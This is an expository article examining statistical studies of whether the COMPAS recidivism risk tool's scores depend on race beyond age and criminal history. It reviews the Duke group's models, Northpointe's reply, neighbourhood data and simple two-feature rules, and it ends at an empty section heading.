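According to the table notes, both versions also included current age, age at first arrest, and the available criminal history items. Any contribution from race is measured after accounting for both ages, so an error in the fitted curve, or the effect of an early first arrest on the score, is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of race.

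Every model predicted better when it included race, but by no more than 0.015 points. Rudin and colleagues therefore hypothesised that COMPAS has "at most weak dependence on race" among people of the same age and criminal history. They argued that, because they had found an almost equally accurate model without race for each model that used it, race and its proxies, apart from age and criminal history, were not necessarily important factors in the score.

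### How large a difference could a small gain hide?

Prediction error is a poor measure of how differently a tool treats two groups. Individual scores vary because of many factors missing from these models, and a moderate difference between groups adds little to that variation. Suppose a formula added 0.2 points to every black defendant's score, and a model that included race could predict scores with an error of 0.560. If half the defendants were black, leaving race out of the model would raise the error to just 0.569, even though the formula used race directly.

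The same reasoning can be reversed to estimate what difference between racial groups the published errors imply. This calculation is not in the paper. It assumes, for simplicity, that race has two values which divide the sample about evenly, and that it is nearly unrelated to the other predictors. Under these assumptions, a difference of *d* points between the groups adds *d*²/4 to the mean squared error of a model that leaves race out. For the linear model of the general score, the squared errors differ by 0.573² − 0.562², or 0.0125. Setting *d*²/4 equal to 0.0125 gives a *d* of about 0.22 points.

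Among defendants under 33, 0.22 points is equivalent to a four-year difference in age. The linear result is therefore compatible with COMPAS giving a 26-year-old black defendant the same score as a 22-year-old white defendant with the same recorded history. For the violence score, the same calculation gives about 0.17 points, which is equivalent to two and a half years of age for people between 22 and 35. Whether these differences are weak is a matter of judgement.

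The assumptions are only roughly right. Black defendants were about half of the people in ProPublica's two-year file, so an even split is reasonable if the comparison is between black defendants and everyone else. But everyone else includes Hispanic defendants, who scored lower than comparable white defendants in ProPublica's model of the general score, so the gap between black and white defendants alone could be smaller than 0.22. However, race was correlated with age and criminal history in this file, which means the same improvement in error corresponds to a larger difference between the groups, because the other predictors already capture some of the same information.

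Chance is unlikely to explain the improvement in the linear model. Adding any variable to a linear regression reduces its error a little on the data used to fit it, but with several thousand defendants a useless variable would have almost no effect. Adding race reduced the remaining squared error by almost 4%.

A comparison inside the paper also makes the race result look less trivial. Before testing race, Rudin and colleagues had used the same method to ask whether the remainder still depended on age. In the linear model of the general score, the error was 0.565 without current age and 0.562 with it. They inferred that they had removed the effect of age successfully. A table note in the 2019 preprint by Rudin and colleagues, missing from the journal version, says that race and age at first arrest were in both of these models. The two tests therefore started from the same full model and took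 out one variable at a time:

| Linear and boosted models of the general score, 2019 preprint | Linear model | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | 0.562 | 0.506 |
| Without current age | 0.565 | 0.512 |
| Without race | 0.572 | 0.520 |

For the general score, removing race increased the prediction error two to three times as much as removing age did. For the violence score, the two increases were about equal. The group had already subtracted an age curve from the scores, so current age should have had little left to contribute. But if the 0.003 increase from removing age indicates no dependence, the 0.010 increase from removing race is harder to dismiss.

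The linear model must also have produced a race coefficient, which would have given the size of the difference directly, in raw score points, with a standard error, but the paper reports only the model's errors. Four years of age is close to the age difference equivalent to ProPublica's race coefficient, by the rough conversion from its age bands. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the two models measure different things, but it doesn't suggest that a better treatment of age makes the racial difference in general scores disappear.

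A remaining difference of this size would not show that COMPAS uses race, since it could come from the missing questionnaire answers or from arrests outside Broward. Rudin and colleagues were aware of this, and the evidence supports their most careful statement, in the abstract, that COMPAS "does not necessarily depend on race" except through age and criminal history. It gives less support to the stronger claims in their discussion that the models performed equally well with and without race as an input and that ProPublica's conclusions were faulty. All eight comparisons in the Duke tables are consistent with ProPublica's finding that black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar ages and local records.

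### Why criminal history explained so little

Criminal history was less closely related to the general score than expected once Rudin and colleagues had subtracted the age curve. They plotted the remainder against the number of prior charges, and then against the sum of the four Criminal Involvement items, which count arrests, jail sentences of 30 days or more, prison terms and probation sentences. Neither plot had a smooth lower edge like the one for age. Boosted trees with all four items predicted the raw score fairly well, but predicted the remainder much less well. The group suggested that much of criminal history's apparent success in predicting the score came from its correlation with age.

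After the effect of age was removed, what remained of the violence score had a clear lower edge when plotted against the sum of the History of Violence items, and the group fitted a second curve to that edge. Subtracting this curve barely changed how well the models could predict what was left, which suggested that a history of violence contributed little to the scores. The group found no pattern for History of Noncompliance, which covers behavior such as breaking the terms of probation. They concluded that both scores depended only weakly on criminal history as these subscales capture it.

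Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, also found that age was the larger influence. Age alone could explain almost 60% of the variation in the violence score, far more than criminal history, gender or race. Rudin and colleagues distrusted that analysis because it used only linear models and the limited variables in ProPublica's file. If young people also have more trouble with work and school, a model without data on those problems will include their effect in the effect of age. This is a fair objection to the 60% figure, but not to the ranking of age above the other factors.

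Calling the role of criminal history "weak" may understate it. In the Duke group's version of ProPublica's regression, which controlled for age bands, each prior charge multiplied the odds of a medium or high general score by 1.17, so ten charges would multiply the odds by almost five. The coefficient was more than twenty times its standard error. Criminal history can matter greatly for people with long records and still explain only a modest share of the variation across all defendants, because most have short records.

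The paper lists several other explanations. The court data could be flawed, or the sheriff's office might count criminal history differently from the researchers. The models might have had the wrong form, though the researchers thought this unlikely because their models were very flexible. COMPAS might rely heavily on the missing questionnaire answers. That would worry the researchers because the questions include how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage and what grades the person got in high school. Or agencies might calculate scores inconsistently because staff enter wrong information.

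To illustrate the last possibility, Rudin and colleagues looked for people with serious records and low violence scores. One defendant with 22 previous arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, scored 1, the lowest decile. Another with 9 arrests and a charge of attempted murder also scored 1. The researchers argued that because only the two age variables can lower a score, scores this low should be impossible unless someone had entered the inputs wrongly or left them out.

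Age and limits on how criminal history is counted may explain some of these cases. On the group's curve, a 50-year-old starts 1.9 points below a 20-year-old on the violence score, and the paper does not give the ages of the people in its list. Most of the history items are also capped. The count of prior arrests for felony assault, for example, stops at "3 or more", so a very long list of charges may add no more than a moderate one. Still, a score of 1 means a defendant ranks in the bottom tenth of the norm group, and errors seem likely in at least the most extreme cases.

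This matters for race because the comparison is supposed to hold criminal history constant, along with age. If the Duke variables measured criminal history badly, black and white defendants who looked alike in the data may have had different records in the COMPAS software. Black defendants in Broward had more prior arrests on average, so when a model controls for a noisy measure of criminal history, some of the effect of the real record shows up as an effect of race. The Duke models could therefore overestimate the racial gap in scores between people with equal records.

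### Northpointe's reply

The *Harvard Data Science Review*, which published the paper in January 2020, invited Northpointe to comment. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the company. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered them in March with *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*.

Jackson and Mendoza said that Rudin and colleagues had mistaken a "clearly informal description" of the violence score for a complete technical one. They said the manual was for practitioners and a discussion of "appropriate variable transformations" was beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues disagreed: "Is this truly an informal description? It is an equation!" They suggested that the real formula might apply a secret transformation to each of the two ages before weighting them, which would produce a curved edge like the one they had found.

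The company's reply helped its critics on this point, because Jackson and Mendoza described COMPAS as a logistic regression on a small number of transformed variables. If the formula transforms its variables, a year of age need not have the same effect at 20 as at 60, and the straight line in the manual was never a reliable guide. Jackson and Mendoza did not defend a linear age effect, but they also did not confirm the particular curve, at least in the passages that the rejoinder quotes.

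Their second objection, a sound one, was that the test for leftover age effects had kept age at first arrest in every model, including those without current age. The two ages are identical for people with no earlier arrest and similar for many others, so a model without current age could recover much of it from age at first arrest. The small increase in error from leaving out current age therefore did not prove that the curve had removed the whole effect of age, and the test could not rule out inputs that combine age with criminal history either. Rudin and colleagues had inferred that, if the effect of age was additive, COMPAS used no such input, "such as the rate of crimes committed over time", although in 2016 the company had named the arrest rate as an input.

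The group replied in its rejoinder that it had looked for a dependence on age at first arrest and had not been able to extract one. Its evidence was a plot of scores against age at first arrest, which had no smooth lower edge. But even a strong effect might leave no clear edge in that plot. The lowest score for people first arrested at 20 would belong to someone who is now old and has hardly any other record, and few such people are likely to be in a file of recent arrests. The criticism matters less for the race comparison, because every version of the models used there included both current age and age at first arrest.

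The company's third objection was that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. One arrest can lead to several charges, so the two counts can differ widely. The researchers had used charges because the arrest file did not say what each arrest was for, which they needed for the History of Violence items. For the rejoinder, they treated all of a person's charges on the same date as one arrest and plotted the general remainder again. The lower edge was somewhat clearer when plotted against the sum of the Criminal Involvement items. They now thought they might recover the effect of criminal history with cleaner data, so part of the puzzle in the original paper probably came from counting charges instead of arrests.

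The way offences were counted also affected one of ProPublica's best-known examples. Its article showed pairs of defendants in which the black defendant had a higher score than a white defendant with a similar or worse record. In one pair, the article listed three previous offences of driving under the influence and one of battery for a white man with a score of 1, and only two misdemeanours for a black defendant with a score of 6. When Rudin and colleagues searched the county clerk's database, they found two drunk-driving cases for the man, both from the same day and so possibly from a single arrest. They warned that hand-picked pairs are weak evidence when the database has many errors, particularly if other inputs to the score are missing. The same warning applies to their own list of defendants with long records and low scores.

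The rejoinder did not use the new arrest counts to repeat the comparison of models with and without race. If adding race improved the models less once they had this better measure of criminal history, differences in criminal record would explain some of the 0.22 points. If the improvement stayed the same, the questions about work, schooling and drugs would become a more likely explanation.

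## What age and record leave unexplained: imitation models and neighbourhood data

In the Duke results, a difference of roughly 0.2 raw points remains between black defendants and others of similar age and recorded history. The formula might use race directly, which the company denies, or it might use facts missing from the Broward file, such as work and drug use, that differ between the groups. Several researchers have investigated this with imitation models, which predict the COMPAS score rather than a new arrest. Most used only ProPublica's file. One added defendants' addresses and found that neighbourhood differences account for about a fifth of the gap between black and white men's scores.

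### Model class reliance

Many imitation models can fit the same scores about equally well but use race to different degrees. Black defendants in Broward are younger on average, so one model may rely on age where another relies partly on race. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) therefore proposed studying all the good models together. Rudin is also the first author of the Duke study.

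They start with a measure for a single model, which they call model reliance. An analyst scrambles a variable by giving each defendant the value that belongs to another defendant chosen at random. The variable keeps its overall distribution but no longer carries any information about the score. Then:

model reliance = prediction error after scrambling ÷ prediction error before scrambling

A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the variable, and a value of 2 means scrambling doubles the error. The analyst then picks a reference model and a margin, and considers every model of the same type whose error is at most that margin above the reference model's. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among those models.

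Fisher and colleagues applied this method to the violence scores of 3,373 black and white defendants. They used a flexible type of model that can fit curves and interactions, and measured error as the squared difference between predicted and actual scores. They set up the models on 500 defendants, used the other 2,873 to calculate reliance, and allowed a margin of about 10%. They scrambled race and sex together as one group, and age, number of priors and whether the current charge was a felony as another.

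| Variables scrambled | Reference model | Range over near-best models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Every near-best model relied more on age, priors and charge than any near-best model relied on race and sex. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so this ordering is a little less certain than the ranges suggest. Fisher and colleagues concluded that race and sex have at most a "modest" influence on the score, and possibly none.

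The lower limit of 1.00 means that some model predicts the scores nearly as well as the reference model without using race or sex, but COMPAS need not resemble that model. The 10% margin also makes this result easy to get. In the Duke group's models of the violence score, leaving out race raised the squared error by between 3.5% and 7%, so a model without race would have fallen within the margin every time. By the calculation applied earlier to the Duke tables, a model could stay within a 10% margin and still miss a racial difference of about 0.3 raw points, which is equivalent to four years of age for a defendant between 22 and 35.

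The upper limit is more informative because it restricts how much race could matter. Fisher and colleagues derived a formula that connects reliance to the size of a group difference. If half the defendants are black and the difference *d* is the same for everyone, the formula reduces to 1 + *d*²/(2*s*²), where *s* is the typical error of the best possible prediction. If *s* is 0.46 raw points, about the error in the Duke violence models, the reference model's 1.09 corresponds to a difference of 0.2 points and the upper limit of 1.56 to a difference of almost 0.5. The second difference is as large as the effect of seven years of age, which is more than "modest" suggests. Both figures assume that race accounts for all the reliance and sex for none, which is unlikely because sex had a slightly larger coefficient than race in ProPublica's violence regression.

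Fisher and colleagues also ran the more familiar test of refitting the model without race and sex, and its error on new defendants fell by 6%. The model was fitted to only 500 people, so the two extra variables probably added more noise than information. The Duke models were fitted to far more defendants and predicted slightly better with race than without it.

To apply the range to COMPAS, Fisher and colleagues had to assume that at least one near-best model relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on their unmeasured proxies. That assumption is hard to check without the missing inputs. Scrambling race also tests only the part of a proxy that varies with race. If COMPAS weighted unemployment heavily, but unemployment differed little between black and white defendants of the same age and record, reliance on race would be low however much unemployment affected individual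 scores.

Similar methods have also produced findings about race and recidivism that are easy to mistake for findings about what determines a COMPAS score. Ning, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, used the Broward file to predict new arrests. Race ranked second among six variables in their best model, although they cite earlier work, based on a wider set of good models, suggesting that such rankings overstate its importance. Their age variable only separated people aged 18 to 20 from everyone else, so race could stand in for much of the age difference between racial groups.

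### How well public records reproduce the score

Public records predict the violence score better than the general score, mainly because age matters so much to it. Stevenson and Slobogin measured how much of the variation in 4,020 defendants' violence scores different sets of variables could explain:

| Variables in the model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Age, current charge, juvenile record, prior arrests, prior prison, race and sex | 72% |
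| Age and number of prior arrests | 68% |
| Age | 57% |
| All criminal history variables, including current charge | about 20% |
| Race and sex | 10% |

Removing age from the full model reduced the explained variation by 48 percentage points, while removing any other single factor, including race, reduced it by 5 points or less. For the general score, age on its own explained only 27% of the variation.

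A difference between groups can have little effect on explained variation, just as it can on prediction error, so race may matter more than these figures suggest. The violence scores in this sample have a standard deviation of 0.86 points. The gap of 0.17 points implied by the Duke tables would account for only 1% of the variation if the two groups were equal in size.

Stevenson and Slobogin acknowledged that employment might explain some of what they attributed to age, but argued that this made little practical difference because young people get higher scores either way. That is reasonable for their purpose, which was to warn judges that a high score may mostly reflect youth. But whether the effect comes from age itself or from employment matters when asking if COMPAS uses race or a proxy for it.

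In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) examined the contribution of race directly. They trained one model to imitate the COMPAS score and another to predict new arrests, using the same defendants and variables for both. Both models were additive, meaning that each prediction is a sum of separate contributions from variables such as age, race and priors, which an analyst can plot and compare. They included race because, if a score has no connection with race beyond the other variables, the imitation model should learn a contribution of zero for it.

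The method worked on two tools with known inputs. For a simple score that predicts whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon, it recovered the exact weights of 3, 1 and 1. For a Chicago police score, it gave no importance to eight variables that the police said they did not use, including race and sex.

For COMPAS, the two models showed similar effects for priors, and for age between 20 and 70, but different effects for race. The imitation model gave black defendants a larger increase in risk, and white defendants a larger reduction, than the arrest model supported. This is consistent with the forward test by Flores and colleagues, which compared arrests among people with the same score and did not control for prior record. Women's scores were also higher than their later arrests warranted. Tan and colleagues warned that discrimination might have affected the arrests as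 well.

The COMPAS imitation was much less accurate than the other two. No model, however flexible, had a typical error clearly below 2 points on the 1 to 10 scale, which is enough to turn a 4 ("low") into a 6 ("medium"). A shortage of data was not the main problem, since adding about 3,000 more defendants reduced the error only from 2.00 to 1.98, and training on 1,000 raised it only to 2.1.

Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS uses information missing from the file, and they tested for it. If that information also helps predict arrests, the model imitating COMPAS and the model predicting arrests should do badly on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other tools. The correlation for COMPAS is weak, and mismatched court records could produce some of it, because a wrong record would spoil both predictions.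 But the company's list of inputs includes questionnaire answers that the file lacks, so some correlation is expected.

### Race as an input and race as a stand-in

Rudin and colleagues object to imitation models of COMPAS for this reason. Their criticism of Stevenson and Slobogin's estimate for age also applies to race. If black defendants are more often out of work than white defendants of the same age and record, a model without employment data will count some of the effect of unemployment as an effect of race.

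A simple formula shows why the scores alone cannot settle the question. Suppose that COMPAS adds *r* points for being black and *c* points for some problem that outsiders cannot see. Let *D* be the difference between the shares of black and white defendants who have that problem, among people of the same age and record. The gap in scores among those people is then

gap = *r* + *c* × *D*

An imitation model with the right controls can estimate the gap, but not its two parts separately. A formula that adds 0.2 points for being black produces a gap of 0.2. A formula that ignores race and adds 1 point for having no high school diploma produces the same gap if 40% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants lack a diploma. The two parts can also cancel each other out, so a gap of zero would not prove that *r* is zero.

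Researchers could tell these two formulas apart if they had the questionnaire answers. Among people with the same answer about schooling, the second formula would give black and white defendants the same score and the first would not. The company says that race is not an input. If that is true, *r* is zero and the whole gap comes from differences in the unseen inputs and errors in the controls, but COMPAS could still be using proxies for race.

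The objection applies equally to the Duke group's own comparison of models with and without race. Because inputs are missing, it is unsafe to treat a race coefficient as proof that COMPAS uses race or to dismiss the gap as a statistical accident.

### Adding defendants' neighbourhoods

In the working paper *Predictive Power at What Cost?* (2019), the economist Ranae Jabri tried to recover some of the missing information from home addresses. She collected addresses from the Broward clerk's records and matched them to census tracts, small areas for which the Census Bureau publishes data on race, poverty and education. She studied only men, because COMPAS uses separate models for men and women. Her sample had 4,775 men, of whom 2,758 were black, 1,592 white and 425 Hispanic. Missing addresses and failed matches had removed almost a quarter of the men she started with, and the cases without matching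 census data were disproportionately white.

Jabri used the raw general score, rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. Black men averaged 0.32 and white men −0.37, a gap of 0.69 before any controls. The black men were five years younger on average and averaged 4.4 priors, compared with 2.2 for the white men. The average black defendant lived in a tract that was 61% black, while the average white defendant lived in one that was 23% black.

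She first predicted scores from age, age squared, number of priors, juvenile record and the severity of the current charge. In some versions she added whether the man had a public defender, as a rough sign of poverty. She then added neighbourhood in two ways. In one, she gave each tract its own term (a fixed effect), which picks up anything that raises or lowers the scores of men who live there. In the other, she used five tract characteristics: the shares of residents who were black, Hispanic, poor, college-educated and in the labour force.

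Jabri writes that her models explain 64 to 65% of the variation in scores. Her tables show 63 to 64% when the models include a term for every tract. This overstates their fit because 352 of the sample's 740 tracts contain a single defendant, whose score the tract term can match perfectly. After the standard adjustment for the number of terms, the models explain 55 to 56%. Without any neighbourhood information, they explain about 52%.

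Neighbourhood adds little to the prediction of individual scores. Jabri attributes 3.7 to 6.7% of the explained variation to it. But neighbourhood accounts for 19.2 to 23.9% of the score gap between black and white men, depending on the version of the model. Adding the public defender variable lowers this share slightly, to between 17.1 and 22.1%.

To divide up the gap, Jabri multiplied the average difference between black and white men on each variable by that variable's weight in the model. Black men had 2.14 more priors on average, for example, and each prior added 0.094 standard deviations. Priors thus account for 0.20 of the 0.69, or about 29%. Her published totals imply the following division for the linear models:

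| Share of the black-white gap in scores | With a term for every tract | With five tract characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Age, priors, juvenile record and current charge | 67% | 66% |
| Neighbourhood | 24% | 21% |
| Left over | 9% | 13% |

A separate analysis of half the sample gave similar results. Age accounted for 34% of the gap, criminal record and current charge for 29%, neighbourhood for 29%, and 8% was left over.

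Age and record explain about two-thirds of the difference in scores between black and white men. The remaining third is about 0.23 standard deviations, equal to the effect of 2.4 priors. In ProPublica's regression, being black had the same effect on the general score as 1.8 priors. The two models differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but both leave a gap equal to the effect of about two priors.

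Neighbourhood can explain much of the racial gap in scores but little of their overall variation, because most of that variation is between people of the same race. Even the full gap of 0.69 standard deviations accounts for only about 11% of the variation among black and white men, so a variable with little effect on individual scores can still explain much of the gap if it differs sharply by race. By contrast, removing priors reduces the variation the model explains by 30%, and priors account for about the same share of the gap.

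Jabri also tested how removing the neighbourhood component would change the errors. She estimated the weights of the five tract characteristics on half the sample, subtracted their contribution from the scores of the other half, and labelled the same number of men higher risk as before.

| | COMPAS score | Score without the neighbourhood component |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, all men | 62.8% | 62.5% |
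| False positive rate, black men | 50.7% | 47.5% |
| False positive rate, white men | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| False negative rate, black men | 28.1% | 29.9% |
| False negative rate, white men | 54.2% | 49.0% |

The gap in false positive rates between black and white men fell from 28.8 to 20.4 percentage points, while overall accuracy barely changed. The rise in white men's rate accounted for more of the narrowing than the change in black men's rate. Most of the gap remained, which suggests that other factors are its main causes.

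### What the tracts may stand for

These results do not show that COMPAS uses addresses. The questionnaire does include questions about crime and gangs in the neighbourhood, and Jabri cites a 2009 paper by the tool's developers that describes a "high crime neighborhood" scale. But many COMPAS scales measure needs and are not used in the risk scores, and the seven inputs that the company listed in 2016 include nothing about where a person lives. Jabri argues that leaving out neighbourhood would reduce racial disparities in scores with little loss of accuracy, but the scores may not use neighbourhood data.

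Tracts more plausibly stand in for the questionnaire answers that nobody outside the company has. A man from a poor tract is more likely to be out of work or to have left school early, either of which would raise his Vocational/Educational score. The weights in Jabri's linear model fit this explanation. Poverty and education account for about 70% of the neighbourhood share of the gap, and the tract's racial composition for about 30%. Drug problems and criminal associates may also vary by tract. Jabri lists criminal associates among the main inputs, based on the 2012 manual, but the company's 2016 list omits them.

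Jabri's error-rate test assumes that the inputs she could not see are unrelated to the tract characteristics. She recognised that if they are related, the tract characteristics may be capturing the effects of those inputs, which would change what the result means. Answers about work and schooling seem almost certain to be related to them. Her test would then roughly estimate the effect of removing the part of those answers that varies by neighbourhood, rather than the effect of removing an address.

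The tracts could also stand in for a defendant's race, which none of Jabri's models of the score includes. If COMPAS secretly added points for being black, her models would attribute some of those points to tracts with many black residents, and some to priors and youth. For the same reason, the 9% left over in the model with a term for every tract probably understates the difference between black and white men who live in the same tract and have the same age and record. A model with both race and tract terms would measure that difference directly.

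Errors in the controls may instead make the neighbourhood share too large. Jabri counted priors only in Broward's records, which omit arrests in other counties, and her linear models give the twentieth prior the same weight as the first. If men from poor tracts have longer records than these counts show, some of what she attributes to neighbourhood is really criminal history. Allowing for curves and interactions among age and record reduced the neighbourhood share from 23.9 to 21.4% in the model with a term for every tract, so the linear form is probably a minor problem, but missing arrests could be a larger one.

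A version of the paper that Jabri circulated in December 2019 has the same main results and is marked "Revision in progress", so the paper may not be final.

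## Rules that use only age and prior record

ProPublica's regression compared the scores of similar defendants. But ProPublica's better-known finding, that COMPAS had a false positive rate of 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants, did not control for age or criminal history. Researchers have therefore tried replacing COMPAS with rules that use little more than these two factors. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) trained a rule on the Broward data using only a defendant's age and number of priors. Its false positive rates were 46% for black defendants and 25% for white defendants, almost the same as COMPAS's.

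Other rules without race as an input also made unequal errors. Rudin and colleagues predicted a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or younger and nobody else. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) gives a list of three short rules based on age, priors and sex. Dressel and Farid also asked people online to make the predictions, with and without telling them the defendant's race. The table compares these with COMPAS.

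| | Accuracy | False positive rate, black / white | False negative rate, black / white |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 7,214 defendants** | | | |
| COMPAS | 65.4% | 44.8% / 23.5% | 28.0% / 47.7% |
| Age and priors | 66.8% | 45.6% / 25.3% | 21.6% / 46.1% |
| Seven features, linear | 66.6% | 42.9% / 25.3% | 24.2% / 47.3% |
| Seven features, non-linear | 65.2% | 31.6% / 20.5% | 39.6% / 56.6% |
| **Sample of 1,000 defendants** | | | |
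| COMPAS | 65.2% | 40.4% / 25.4% | 30.9% / 47.9% |
| People not told race | 67.0% | 37.1% / 27.2% | 29.2% / 40.3% |
| People told race | 66.5% | 40.0% / 26.2% | 30.1% / 42.1% |
| **Other rules** | | | |
| Aged 24 or younger | – | about 10 points higher for black defendants | about 10 points higher for white defendants |
| Three-rule list | 66.5% | higher for black defendants | higher for white defendants |

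Every row shows the pattern ProPublica reported for COMPAS, with more false positives among black defendants and more false negatives among white defendants. The gap varies a good deal, partly because some rules label more people as higher risk than others do.

### Dressel and Farid's models

Dressel and Farid used ProPublica's file of 7,214 defendants. They excluded race and chose seven features: age, sex, the current charge, whether that charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and the numbers of adult priors, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours.

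Their main model was a logistic regression, the method ProPublica had used, but here the outcome was a new arrest within two years instead of a high score. With two features, the model has the form

log-odds of a new arrest = *a* + *b* × age + *c* × priors

The software chooses *a*, *b* and *c* to fit the outcomes of past defendants. The rule predicts that anyone whose estimated risk exceeds a cut-off will reoffend. If each prior counted as much as being three years younger, a 30-year-old with three priors would have the same estimated risk as a 27-year-old with two or a 36-year-old with five. A judge could draw the cut-off as a straight line on a chart of age against priors.

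Dressel and Farid trained each model on a random 80% of the defendants and tested it on the remaining 20%. They repeated this 1,000 times with different random splits and averaged the results. A model tested on the same defendants it was trained on can look accurate just by fitting peculiarities of that group.

The seven-feature model was right 66.6% of the time and COMPAS 65.4%, a difference that Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* describes as not significant. A model with only age and priors was right 66.8% of the time, so dropping the other five features did not reduce accuracy. Dressel and Farid also tried a more flexible model, a support vector machine, on all seven features. It was right 65.2% of the time, so the simplicity of the linear models does not seem to have lowered their accuracy.

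The abstract compares these two features with the 137 that COMPAS supposedly uses, but it would be fairer to compare them with the six or seven inputs to the risk score, most of which measure age or criminal history. This makes it less surprising that a rule based on age and priors performed so similarly to COMPAS.

### How close the match is

Multiplying the percentages by the counts in ProPublica's table converts them to numbers of people, assuming the average results from the test samples hold for the whole file.

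| | COMPAS | Age and priors |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants with no new arrest, labelled higher risk | 805 | about 820 |
| White defendants with no new arrest, labelled higher risk | 349 | about 375 |
| Black defendants with a new arrest, labelled low risk | 532 | about 410 |
| White defendants with a new arrest, labelled low risk | 461 | about 445 |

False positives were nearly the same for the two-feature rule and COMPAS. The two-feature rule missed about 120 fewer black defendants who were later arrested again, so its gap in false negative rates between black and white defendants was larger, at 24.5 percentage points against 19.7 for COMPAS. Its gap in false positive rates was 20.3 points against 21.3.

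The two-feature rule also comes about as close to predictive parity as COMPAS does. By the same calculation, among defendants the rule labelled higher risk, about 65% of black defendants and 58% of white defendants had a new arrest. For COMPAS, the figures were 63% and 59%. ProPublica and Northpointe could therefore have had the same argument about the two-feature rule as they had about COMPAS, using almost the same numbers.

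Comparing error-rate gaps is only fair if the rules label similar shares of people higher risk. The two-feature rule labelled about 62% of black defendants and 37% of white defendants higher risk, close to COMPAS's 59% and 35%. The support vector machine labelled only about 46% and 30%, which helps to explain why its gap in false positive rates was just 11 points. It was not clearly fairer, since it missed 40% of the black defendants and 57% of the white defendants who had a new arrest.

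In *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods* (2019), the political scientist Kirk Bansak refitted the seven-feature models and found that their false positive rate depends heavily on the cut-off. His logistic regression labelled people higher risk when their estimated probability of a new arrest passed 50%, and its overall false positive rate was between 18% and 26%. Dressel and Farid's linear model, with the same seven features, had a combined rate of about 35% for black and white defendants. The other racial groups in the file are too small to account for the difference, so Dressel and Farid probably used a lower cut-off or made some equivalent adjustment. The two versions had nearly the same overall accuracy.

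Bansak fitted both a logistic regression and boosted trees, and both had a higher false positive rate for black defendants and a higher false negative rate for white defendants. This helps confirm that the pattern does not come from Dressel and Farid's code, though Bansak used the same defendants and features. Age and priors were also the most important predictors in his models, followed by the charge.

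Because ProPublica's two-year file overstates how common new arrests were, a model trained on it will tend to overestimate risk. With correct outcomes and the same cut-off, the trained rules would probably label fewer people in both groups as higher risk, and their error rates would change. There is no obvious reason for the gap between the groups to disappear.

### Convictions, charges or arrests

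Dressel and Farid call their second feature the number of previous convictions, but the column in ProPublica's file probably counts something broader. Among researchers who used the column, Bansak describes it as "prior charges", and Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) describe it as past arrests in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*.

A conviction requires a guilty plea or a verdict, while an arrest or charge may end with prosecutors dropping the case. Of two defendants listed in this file with four priors each, one could therefore have four convictions and the other none. The mislabelling does not change the error rates, because the model uses the same numbers whatever the column is called. But it does mean that the rule behind those error rates was not based on convictions alone, so a county that wanted to use only proven offences could not assume that a conviction-based rule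 would be equally accurate or have the same racial gap.

The label for prior crimes may have mattered more in the experiment with people. According to a *Wired* report in the AI Incident Database, the descriptions shown to participants gave the number of prior crimes a defendant had been "convicted of". Participants may have judged some defendants more harshly than if the descriptions had said "arrested for" or "charged with".

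### People who were not told a defendant's race

For this experiment, Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from the file and used the seven features to write a short description of each. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read 50 descriptions and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. After every answer, the participant learned whether it was correct.

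Dressel and Farid had 20 people judge each defendant, with 400 participants in all, and took the majority's answer as the group's prediction. They then repeated the experiment with new participants and added the defendant's race to the description.

Groups of people who did not know the defendant's race correctly predicted reoffending 67.0% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS on the same 1,000 defendants. A news report in the AI Incident Database gives the groups' false positive rates as 37.1% for black defendants and 27.2% for white defendants, and their false negative rates as 29.2% and 40.3%. People's predictions can therefore have different error rates by race even when they are based only on age, sex, charges and priors.

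The gaps in error rates between black and white defendants are smaller for the human predictions than for COMPAS in the same sample, at 10 points against 15 for false positives and 11 against 17 for false negatives. But the sample probably contains only about 250 black and 200 white defendants with no new arrest, so chance could account for much of that difference. COMPAS's gap in false positive rates was also smaller in this sample than in the full file, at 15 points against 21, which shows how much these figures can change when researchers draw 1,000 people from 7,214.

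Telling participants the defendant's race made little difference to their accuracy, which fell from 67.0% to 66.5%. The gap in false positive rates rose from 10 to 14 percentage points. That increase is small for a sample of this size, but one would expect a rise if knowing race affected some participants' judgement.

Similar accuracy and similar error rates do not mean that people and COMPAS agreed about individuals. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) puts their agreement at 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants. Together with the two accuracy figures, this implies the following split:

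| | COMPAS right | COMPAS wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 507 | 163 |
| People wrong | 145 | 185 |

The crowd and COMPAS disagreed on 308 defendants, with one right and the other wrong in each case. Almost a third of the defendants would therefore have received a different label if the county had used the crowd instead of the software. The two still agreed more often than the 55% or so expected if their errors had been unrelated, so they were responding to some of the same information. The two-feature rule could disagree with COMPAS just as often, because its overall error rates don't show how often the two agree on individual defendants.

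### Disputes about the human comparison

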